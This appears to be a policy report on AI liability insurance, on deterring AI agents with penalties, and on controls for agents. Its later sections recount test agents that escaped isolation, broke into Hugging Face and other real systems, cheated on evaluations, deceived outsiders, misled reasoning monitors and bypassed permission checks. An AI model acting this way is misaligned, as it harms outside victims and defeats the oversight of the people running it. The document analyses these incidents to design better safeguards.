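The most serious objection is that insurers are also judgment-proof in the largest disasters. An insurer with $20 billion has no more to lose from a $16 trillion catastrophe than from a $20 billion one. Weil accepts this, and would add public oversight and require insurers to disclose their risk assessments. He also expects precautions against smaller harms to give some protection against the largest ones, because many of the precautions are the same. For example, tighter containment during testing would have helped to prevent the Hugging Face hack and would also reduce the risk of something much worse.

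### The retreat of insurers from AI

If a law required developers to buy this insurance today, few insurers would sell it. Most AI risk falls under what insurers call silent coverage, meaning ordinary business policies that cover AI only because they do not mention it. Insurers are now removing this coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for the American industry, issued an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because someone alleged that AI was used. Others, such as AIG, obtained permission for exclusions they had no immediate plans to use.

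Specialist insurers have begun to offer policies that explicitly cover AI, usually with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover, a small fraction of the claims against it. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds. A company can evidently pay much more than its insurance covers, but the insurance available falls far short of claims that large.

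Insurers have good reasons for caution. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), one of several recent attempts to apply the industry's traditional tests to AI, reduces them to six, including that losses be random and that both sides find the premium acceptable. AI does badly on the tests that concern the size of the largest possible loss and how much the insurer knows. When thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault can produce thousands of claims on the same day, so insurers cannot rely on their usual method of spreading independent risks. The cost of a single failure is also hard to predict. An Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while a deepfake of executives at the engineering firm Arup cost the firm $25 million.

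Developers pass much of the risk to their customers. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms cap a customer's recovery at the fees paid in the previous twelve months, except for intellectual property claims. A clinic that pays $2,400 a year could recover no more than $2,400 from OpenAI if a wrong answer led to a million-dollar lawsuit. The clinic may be unable to pay the patient, and its own insurance may now exclude claims involving AI.

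Large developers can also set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive may save tax, but it puts no outsider's money at risk and is unlikely to refuse its owner anything. Trout would bar captives, because a law that accepted them would let the richest developers comply without submitting to anyone else's judgment.

Insurers expect the market to recover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think policies worth billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data on incidents and agree on standards and tests. Many of the contributors work for insurers or AI companies, including the AI insurance startup that published the report, so they have an interest in that forecast.

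### Whether insurers make their customers safer

The evidence comes from other industries and is mixed. Cyber insurance is the closest comparison and the least encouraging. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS summarises, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and required little security from their customers. By routinely reimbursing ransoms, insurers may also have helped finance the criminals. Some supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's losses in court but makes another attack more likely.

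In reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) points to more recent practice. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require controls such as two-step sign-in. Older successes include the laboratory that fire insurers founded to test electrical equipment and the crash-test ratings that car insurers paid for. After American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices were changing anyway, so insurers can't be credited with the whole fall.

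These cases suggest that insurers improve safety when they can inspect the risk and are unlikely to lose customers by being strict. A competitive market in AI insurance might meet neither condition. Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers, because its members would share an interest in preventing one another's disasters and no single member would control it.

### The nuclear precedent

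Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up American coverage in layers. Trout and colleagues put the first layer at about $500 million, from private insurers, and the second at about $13 billion, which all reactor owners jointly pay after an accident at any reactor. The government backstops any further losses. European countries have a smaller scheme under the Paris Convention. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), it provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from other member states.

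*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), an early proposal to copy the American system, recommended making developers strictly liable for AI catastrophes. Liability would also be exclusive, so that victims could sue only the developer, and capped, so that insurers could afford to cover it. Bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so if the law sets the cap well above the developer's assets and requires insurance up to it, the developer has to pay for more of the risk than before.

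Nuclear insurers inspect plants, and the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join a body that sets standards. That body once got a utility's chief executive removed by telling the board and the federal regulator about warnings he had ignored. Insurers in the 1970s also estimated the risk of a serious incident roughly correctly, at about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000 years. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate works out to an incident about every four years, and the government's to one about every 200 years.

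Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90 percent. Insurers probably contributed, but so did a strict federal regulator and the shock of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and their effects are hard to separate.

The comparison is weakest on the number and location of the risks. CSIS points out that the Act covers about a hundred reactors in known places, under one regulator, and that an accident happens at a single reactor. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses at once, and insurers might argue for years about whether these were one event. The Act's approach fits better where a developer loses control of its own system during testing, because there are few such companies and it is clear who was responsible.

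### Catastrophes that nobody can insure

Some proposals aim to make developers pay for risks that exceed even the nuclear layers. Weil would have courts respond to a near miss with punitive damages high enough to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked. Consider a practice with a 1% chance of causing a $50 million accident and a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, which no court will ever collect. To make the developer bear that cost, courts would have to add $10 billion to the damages for each $50 million accident.

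*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) raises the objections that American courts have never used punitive damages this way, that doing so may be unconstitutional, and that judges and juries would be guessing at the probabilities. Developers might find good lawyers a better investment than safety. Many developers could not pay the $10 billion in the example either. The threat of damages is also weak if a catastrophe is likely to happen without a smaller accident first, and a developer might learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

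Friedman proposes making all frontier developers jointly liable for damages that one of them cannot pay. Each would owe a share based on its risk, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Developers would then have a reason to watch one another and share safety tools. To discourage developers from relying on their rivals' money, Friedman suggests that the others should normally pay only after the developer that caused the harm has exhausted its own funds.

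Joint liability enlarges the fund, but five companies worth $300 billion each would still have only $1.5 trillion between them, less than a tenth of the cost of the pandemic. The more serious objection is that a developer may have to pay for harm caused by a rival whose work it can neither inspect nor stop. Friedman's formula would not help much, because it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size but are poor indicators of how careful it is.

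*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, through which investors could supply some of the missing money. Buyers of these bonds earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The full sum is set aside in advance, so payment doesn't depend on an insurer's promise. That makes the bonds expensive, and Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors would also have to judge a risk that the developer understands far better than they do.

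Trout proposes that the government insure developers against the worst disasters and charge them a fee for every large training run, based on the expected cost of the catastrophes the run might cause. The fee is closer to a tax than to insurance in that developers pay it beforehand, so it works even for disasters after which nobody could pay compensation.

Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how others would answer. The Bayesian Truth Serum method would then reward answers that turned out to be more common than people had predicted. If 30% of experts thought a disaster likely, but experts had on average predicted 15%, those who gave that answer would earn a bonus. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than other people do, so answering honestly is usually the best way to earn the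 bonus. Officials would leave out answers from a developer's own experts when calculating that developer's fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. The formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the total. If four developers gave $1 million each to a project, it would receive $16 million, whereas a project with a single $4 million contribution would receive $4 million.

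Experts' honest answers can still be wrong, and there have been no catastrophes to check them against. If their estimates of the chance of a $10 trillion disaster ranged from one in a million to one in 10,000 per training run, the fee could be anywhere from $10 million to $1 billion. Trout criticises the fees nuclear operators pay for government indemnity because they depend only on a plant's maximum power, so running the plant carefully doesn't lower the fee. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the amount of computing used, which would have the same flaw unless the experts also judged each developer's precautions.

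## Whether AI agents respond to threatened penalties

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Agents have broken into real computer systems, as in the Hugging Face hack. An agent owns nothing, so a court has no assets to take from it, but some legal scholars think the law could still deter agents directly. A threatened penalty could influence an agent that has no assets and feels no fear if the agent weighed the penalty when choosing what to do.

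### The argument for deterring machines

The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *‘Hard AI Crime’*, imagine an AI trading agent whose only goal is profit. It learns that it can make more money by spoofing, which means placing large orders that it intends to cancel before anyone can accept them. A person who did this deliberately would be committing a crime. The argument has six steps:

1. Some AI agents choose whichever action they expect to serve their goal best, and sometimes that action is a crime.
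2. There may be no human to blame, because the people who built and used the agent neither intended the crime nor could reasonably have foreseen it.
3. Courts can't fairly blame the agent either, because it cannot respond to moral reasons.
4. Deterrence, as economists describe it, doesn't require blame. It requires an actor that compares expected gains with expected losses.
5. An agent of this kind makes exactly that comparison.
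6. The law can therefore deter it by attaching a cost to the crime that outweighs the gain.

Becker's model of the rational offender could describe the trading agent well, even if it describes burglars poorly. Critics of the economic theory object that people misjudge odds, and that punishing someone purely to deter others treats that person as a tool. Neither objection applies to a machine that engineers designed to calculate and that has no moral rights.

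In Nerantzi and Sartor's example, market manipulation is worth 10 units to the agent if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages the agent's reputation. Honest trading is worth 2. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates the market. A sanction of 100 for detected manipulation lowers the expected value to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, so the agent trades honestly.

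Any sanction above 38 would have been enough to deter manipulation. But if the agent cut the chance of detection below about 8%, manipulation would be worthwhile again, even with a sanction of 100. With a much larger sanction, the agent would have to reduce the chance of detection further, but Nerantzi and Sartor don't want the sanction to be unlimited, because an agent may occasionally have a good reason to break a rule and the authorities may sanction the wrong agent.

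The fifth step is the weakest for now. Nerantzi and Sartor acknowledge that agents of this kind are still rare and mostly confined to laboratories and universities. Most agents that businesses use today are language models, which have written instructions and habits acquired in training, but no formula to which an engineer could add a penalty of 100. Only experiments can settle whether they weigh penalties at all.

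### Is a built-in cost a threat?

Suppose engineers write a fixed cost of 100 for spoofing into the trading agent's formula. The agent would then avoid spoofing even if the regulator stopped issuing fines. By the test applied to other safeguards, this is prevention. As with refusal training, the developer has changed what the system will do.

The engineers could instead have the agent look up the current fines and estimate the chance of incurring one. The fines would deter this agent, since it would start spoofing if enforcement stopped. But its owner would pay them, and the formula represents the owner's interests. This is ordinary deterrence of the principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the agent does the calculation on the principal's behalf.

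Nerantzi and Sartor don't separate these two designs. They describe the sanction as a disadvantage for the agent to weigh beforehand, and say it is not strictly a punishment. They would require anyone who deploys such an agent to build in some mechanism for obeying the law. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project similarly would punish only principals who leave out the mechanism or delegate carelessly. It compares agents to children, who may act deliberately without being blameworthy. Under both proposals, the threat of punishment falls on people and is meant to make them install what is often a preventive control.

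A simpler mechanism would be a flat ban on spoofing. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that engineers could build an agent that checks every action against the law, but they see two advantages in counting penalties as costs instead. One calculation can handle both profit and legality, and the agent can still break a rule when compensation is legally preferable to compliance. For example, American law generally lets a company break a contract and pay damages if that is cheaper than performing it.

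This argument is good when applied to contracts but poor when applied to serious crimes. A penalty that is always high enough to prevent the crime has the same effect as a ban. If the penalty is too low, or the agent underestimates the chance of detection, the agent commits the crime. Nerantzi and Sartor also suggest combining absolute bans on the gravest crimes with high penalties for the rest, which seems more sensible.

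### The case for convicting the machine

In 2015 an art project called Random Darknet Shopper gave a program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online market. The program bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and Swiss police seized it along with its purchases. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use this case to introduce a harder one, in which volunteers around the world write a program to buy supplies for student rooms, and it learns to buy drugs in a way none of them could have foreseen. They ask whether a court should convict the program.

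Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for convicting an AI program of a crime. A conviction could deter others and express society's condemnation. The law already convicts companies when harm results from faulty procedures and can't easily be traced to one employee's wrongdoing. The punishment might be deactivation or reprogramming, or it might fall on the people and companies behind the program.

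They nevertheless decide against punishing AI, which would require radical changes to criminal law and could confuse people about what a conviction means. It could also hurt innocent people connected with the machine and encourage claims that a machine capable of committing crimes should also have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, with wider civil liability if necessary.

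If the aim is deterrence, fining the owner is better than penalizing the agent, because a court doesn't have to decide whether software has a guilty mind. Nerantzi and Sartor object that civil penalties may be smaller than the gain from the crime. That is a reason to raise the penalties, which legislators can do without imposing them on the agent.

Fines on principals would be even more effective if agents took them into account. A company might then not need to supervise every decision its agent made, because the agent would avoid breaches likely to cost the company money.

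### A purchasing agent and an environmental rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested whether AI agents respond to threatened penalties. They set up twelve language models as "Penny", a purchasing assistant in a fictional company's chat system, with instructions to get good value. An employee asked Penny which of five suppliers should provide printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, but had no environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days.

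In the firmest version, Penny's instructions said that a state regulation "requires" certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. Some versions stopped there, while others added a fine and described the chance of an audit catching the company, using only words such as "unlikely". Obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400. If the words meant chances of 20%, 50% and 80%, the expected fines were $480, $2,400 and $5,760. A company that cared only about money would therefore break the rule at $480, be indifferent at $2,400 and obey at $5,760.

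The table shows how often each model chose a certified supplier under the firm wording.

| Model | No fine mentioned | $2,400, "unlikely but possible" | $4,800, "possible" | $7,200, "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5, Nemotron 3, MiniMax M2.7, Grok 4.1 (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 92% | 92% |
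| Mistral Small | 96% | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| GLM 4.7 | 83% | 62% | 70% | 93% |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | 48% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 86% | 100% |

Mentioning a small, unlikely fine reduced Gemini's compliance by two thirds and Gemma's by about half, but made no difference to five other models. Compliance fell by 4 to 12 points in four others, which may be chance because Okamoto and colleagues ran each combination only about 25 times. With the large fine, ten models obeyed every time and the other two obeyed more than 90% of the time.

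With softer wording, more of the models complied less under a small fine than with no fine. When the instructions said only that the state had "enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k", Grok chose a certified supplier 60% of the time with no fine mentioned, 8% with the small fine and 100% with the large one. Kimi's rates were 93%, 40% and 97%. Part of this may be due to the prompt, which now gave the price of using an uncertified supplier without saying that this was forbidden.

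### Calculation or a price for breaking the rule

One explanation is that these models correctly calculate the expected fine and respond to it. Gemini's compliance rises with the expected fine, from 34% to 86% to 100%, as Becker's theory predicts. A third version of the instructions, which said that certification was "not mandatory", further supports this explanation. Under that version, GPT-OSS and Qwen never chose a certified supplier when no fine was mentioned, and always did when the fine was medium or large. The prospect of a fine evidently affected their choices, since the rule itself no longer did.

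A model that only compared costs should have obeyed least when no fine was mentioned, but in that case Gemini obeyed every time under the firm wording. Okamoto and colleagues explain this with a 2000 study by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as a service they could pay for. On this view, the fine made breaking the rule seem like something that could be paid for rather than something forbidden, and in Penny's case the fine was low.

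The same result could come from sensible calculation. Someone who knows only that the law requires something may assume that the penalty for ignoring it is serious. Learning that the penalty is $2,400 and unlikely would reduce the expected sanction. Okamoto and colleagues did not measure what penalty the models assumed when the instructions mentioned none, so comparing compliance with and without a fine can't separate the two explanations.

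Gemini's compliance also varied with the word used for the penalty. At the medium level, it complied 64% of the time when the instructions said "fine" and 28% when they said "charge". This could be because "charge" sounds more like a price, but Gemini complied more often when the word was "surcharge" (60%) than when it was "penalty" (48%), the opposite of what that explanation predicts. With 25 trials for each word, this is weak evidence.

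Tests in which the company applied pressure give better evidence that the models do not calculate exactly. In one test, which used the softer wording, the board told staff to minimise costs and not to let fines stand in the way when the expected fine was less than the extra cost of complying. With the large fine, the expected fine was much more than that cost, so the board's own policy favoured a certified supplier. Kimi, DeepSeek, Grok, Gemini and Gemma still chose a certified supplier no more than 4% of the time. They seem to have followed the general demand for savings without comparing the two amounts.

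A note in which a manager authorised any supplier and promised to deal with compliance questions had a similar effect. Grok, Gemini and Gemma then never chose a certified supplier, even when the company still faced a large and likely fine. Under the softer wording with the small fine, every model's compliance also fell to 9% or less when the employee said that the toner was needed quickly and the certified suppliers were too slow.

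Grok and Gemini complied far more often when told that a colleague's office had just paid a $4,800 fine for a similar order. Under the softer wording with the small fine, compliance rose from 8% to 92% for Grok and from 12% to 80% for Gemini. Greater certainty of punishment could have caused the rise, as it seems to in humans. So could the mention of a fine twice as large, or the statement that the legal department wanted staff to keep it in mind.

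Neither explanation fits all twelve models. Some treat a firmly worded rule as binding regardless of the fine. Gemini and Gemma seem to weigh the penalty roughly, until someone in the company tells them that saving money matters more. Okamoto and colleagues suggest leaving the size of the fine out of the instructions for such models. That could help a company that wants to obey the law, but an agent with internet access may find the figure anyway. A government can address the cause by making the expected fine exceed the cost of compliance.

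The experiment covers one kind of purchase in a fictional company, and none of the models is among the strongest now available. Encouragingly, 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified came with an explanation that mentioned the rule, so a supervisor who read the explanations could have noticed most of them. Models may not keep mentioning the rule, because penalties applied in training can make misbehaviour less visible without removing it, as Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) observe in *Deviant Machines*.

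### A town of agents under threat

The fines in the purchasing experiment were imposed on the company, but Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) penalised the agents themselves in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They built a simulated town modelled on Emergence AI's project Emergence World, where a town of agents running on Grok had turned violent and lost all ten inhabitants within four days. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case.

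Their town also had ten agents. Each took one turn per simulated hour and had 39 tools, including ones for talking, voting and working for credits. Four of the tools let agents commit crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and burning buildings. In the later studies, punching or intimidating somebody also earned the offender Influence, a score that determined how much an agent's work paid.

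Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared several ways of dealing with crime:

- With no enforcement, crimes simply happened.
- Under prevention, the software refused all four criminal tools.
- Under deterrence with witnesses, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the system accepted the report with a probability based on police figures from New South Wales, from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. The offender then received a sanction at once.
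- Under deterrence with a signed record, the system logged every action in a form nobody could alter, so it could prove any report of a real crime.

The first comparison of deterrence and prevention ran for three simulated days. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. In the next study, which ran for two days, they could report from anywhere. The figures below are totals for five runs.

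| | Crimes | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reports at the police station only** | | | |
| No enforcement | 191 | 3 | 0 |
| Deterrence with witnesses | 267 | 43 | 17 |
| Deterrence with a signed record | 260 | 11 | 11 |
| Prevention | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reports from anywhere** | | | |
| Deterrence with witnesses | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| Deterrence with a signed record | 118 | 39 | 36 |

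Prevention also produced zero crimes in three runs of an earlier study. That result was built into the design, since an agent can't commit a crime with a tool the software refuses to run. The attempts are more informative, because agents kept trying even though their instructions told them how the system worked. The software refused 124 attempts over the eight runs. In another run, which allowed a limited number of each crime, agents used up the allowance for intimidation and moved on to punching. This displacement means that a ban has to cover every harmful tool.

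### Better proof and repeated offences

Once agents could report from anywhere, the signed record raised the share of proven reports from 42% to 92%. The other three reports did not match any crime. Crime was lower with the record in four of five pairs of runs, and the total number of crimes fell by 23%, from 154 to 118. But agents under the record also read in their instructions that a reported crime "is always proven", so the fall may be due to the proof, the warning or chance.

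One agent, called Anchor, committed 233 of these 272 crimes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the fall to the other nine agents, whose crimes dropped from 28 to 11, but that accounts for only 17 of the 36 fewer crimes. Anchor's crimes fell from 126 to 107, a proportionally smaller drop that could easily be chance when runs vary so much.

Sanctions did not stop the agents that received them. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the same agent committed another crime, typically within one simulated hour. Seven of the remaining eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time to offend again. Anchor received 54 of the 57.

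Sanctions did not end Anchor's offending, but they may still have affected it. Anchor committed a crime about every two hours on average, so another would usually have followed soon with or without a sanction. A better test would compare Anchor's offending in the hours after punished crimes with its offending in the hours after unpunished ones.

The expected penalty for intimidation was also still smaller than the gain. By Hyland-Wood and colleagues' rough calculation, an intimidation gained the offender 80 points of Influence, and a proven report took away 210. Because agents reported only about a third of crimes, the expected penalty was about 69 points even with the signed record, which made proof nearly certain, and about 34 with witnesses. An agent that calculated perfectly would have gone on intimidating others. With perfect proof, agents would have had to report more than 38% of intimidations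 for the expected penalty to outweigh the gain.

A larger sanction might not have deterred Anchor either. Its profile included the instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict, not as a loss. In this respect it resembled an attacker who wants a trial for the publicity. Removing the benefits of Influence did not clearly reduce crime, which also suggests that the profile mattered more than the rewards.

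Reporting harmed some of the agents that did it. In the study where agents could report from anywhere, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Prevention avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a victim coming forward.

These results come from one model and, in effect, one offender, Anchor, which was instructed to seek conflict, so they may not apply to typical agents. Each study tested each form of deterrence in only five runs, and crime varied widely between runs with the same rules. The three researchers designed the technology behind the signed record and the refusals, so they have an interest in its success. However, they fixed their hypotheses before the main runs of each study and published all their data, which makes selective reporting less likely.

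### Whom to threaten

The two experiments give no good reason to rely on an agent's response to penalties, but they don't prove that agents can't be deterred. Several models obeyed when the company faced a large and likely fine. No sanction in the town was both likely and large enough to make intimidation unprofitable, so nobody knows whether a less combative agent would have stopped. The results also don't refute Nerantzi and Sartor, whose argument concerns agents with an explicit formula for weighing costs. Stronger models may calculate better. Agents may also respond differently if they remember past sanctions for months, or if they have their own money or legal standing, as some scholars propose.

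Tests of newer models give little reason to expect that higher stakes alone will control an agent. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, on tasks where they could file false records or use a forbidden tool. Changing the potential gains or losses had mixed effects. The models broke the rules more consistently when something in the task gave them a reason to, or when the permitted tool permanently failed. An internal reporting rule that conflicted with the facts raised the average share of false records from 1.2% to 24.8%.

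An agent's response to a penalty therefore depends heavily on its instructions and circumstances, which people control. The same purchasing agent may obey an environmental rule one day and ignore it the next because a manager has pinned a note to the chat. Unlike the agent, the manager has a job and savings that a penalty could take away.

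## Controls for AI agents and duties for the people who run them

The organisations that test AI agents are among those responsible for them. Between January and July 2026, agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) were testing broke into outsiders' computer systems or tried to deceive outsiders. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone real. All three organisations have published accounts of these incidents, which show where somebody could have stopped the agents.

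### What happened in the tests

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had left off many of the safeguards it gives customers, and it intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved that week. Most already had the right answer through cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

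Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that there was no sign of tampering with its public models. The company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to the police before anyone knew where it came from. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

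OpenAI missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. The people who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how much this mattered. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

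AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise. To test the models' full capabilities, AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not need to escape, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

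Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three break-ins, and the company later found a fourth, from January. An outside firm had built the tests, and a mistake had left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it used credentials stolen from a security company. When Anthropic contacted two of the victims in July, neither had noticed the break-in.

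Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic revised that judgement in September because further tests suggested that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk real harm to finish an exercise. The company still believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

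### Handlers, guardians and place managers

Criminologists can analyse cases like these without settling what the offender was thinking. Routine activity theory, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed in 1979, holds that a crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and nobody present can protect it. Later work distinguished three parties who might prevent the crime. A handler has influence over the offender, a guardian protects the target, and a place manager runs the setting. If a teenager steals from a shop, these might be a parent, a security guard and the manager of the shopping centre.

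Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the three roles to AI agents. The handler instructs and monitors the agent, the guardian secures the system the agent might attack, and the place manager runs an environment where the agent operates, such as a test system or a public software registry.

All three failed in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was the handler, and its monitor was not running. OpenAI was also the place manager, and an internal service that supplied software to the agents gave them a way out to the internet. Hugging Face was the guardian. Its security system detected the attack but did not rate it serious enough to call the staff on duty.

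| | OpenAI's tests | AISI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | Monitor not running | Filters off, no live monitoring of the test | Filters off, no effective live monitoring |
| Place manager | Internal service gave a way out | Internet access left open on purpose | Internet access left open by mistake |
| Guardian | Noticed but did not call staff | Maintainer refused the code | Two victims did not notice |

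This analysis locates gaps well but can't measure how much each one matters. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents, all of which somebody had noticed and disclosed. They have no count of the tests in which a role went unfilled and nothing happened, and they don't claim to show what caused the attacks. Having three roles also doesn't guarantee three independent checks, since OpenAI held two of the roles at Hugging Face.

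They assign the main duty of prevention to the developer in most kinds of incident, with smaller shares for testing partners, operators and platforms. They assign none to the agent, because it controls none of the conditions in which it works. For example, the developer has to train the model to stop safely.

### Permissions and isolation

The simplest control is to give an agent only the access its task requires. A purchasing agent that can order only from certified suppliers can't break an environmental rule, whatever a manager writes in the chat. AISI had given its agents full internet access so they could download tools, and admits it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access and is building narrower controls.

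Limits on an agent must also apply to any sub-agents it creates. Lemieux and Abouzeid mention an agent, run by an Anthropic employee, that started sub-agents whose outdated instructions bypassed permission checks. One sub-agent deleted other computing jobs, probably by accident.

Written limits are weaker than technical ones but still useful. None of Anthropic's four test prompts stated which systems were off limits. When the company replayed parts of the incident involving an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and held back only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic now asks testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim about the test ("You do not have internet access"). If the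 claim is false, the agent may assume that everything it finds online is part of the exercise.

Someone has to check that isolation works, since neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that the connection was open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) calls for outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.

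Testing the isolation around AI agents may not be enough to contain them. OpenAI had tested its isolation, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

### Monitoring with the power to stop work

If isolation can fail, someone must be able to notice when it does and halt the agent. AISI ended every run within an hour of its first alert, but the unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network security because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

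A warning also has to reach someone with authority to act on it. In late May, OpenAI staff saw warning signs, but the work continued. The company now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Requiring staff to justify continuing is sensible when a pause loses some research time and a mistake may harm an outsider.

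Partial monitoring can be slow to detect misbehavior. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe an OpenAI training run in which a model wrote instructions to itself to conceal mistakes. A monitor that covered 20% of the samples caught this six weeks later.

Monitors that rely on an agent's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model insisted that it was in a simulation and they treated the situation as one too. Another set of monitors, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the attacks. Developers therefore need to check what an agent does as well as what it writes. Both companies tested their monitors after studying the incidents, so the results may overstate how well the monitors work, and an unfamiliar kind of misconduct could be harder to catch.

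### A permitted way to give up

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed by permitted means, and got no credit for stopping, kept looking for other means.

Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable. That suits an exercise with a known answer, but it is less practical for a company that wants to find the limits of its models, and impossible for a business that doesn't know whether the cheap part it wants is still in stock anywhere. Giving the model an approved way to stop is more widely useful. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The grader has to check that the task really is broken, or the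 model may learn to give up whenever the work is hard.

This control reduces the pressure on agents to break rules but does not remove it. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

### Checks where agents meet other people's systems

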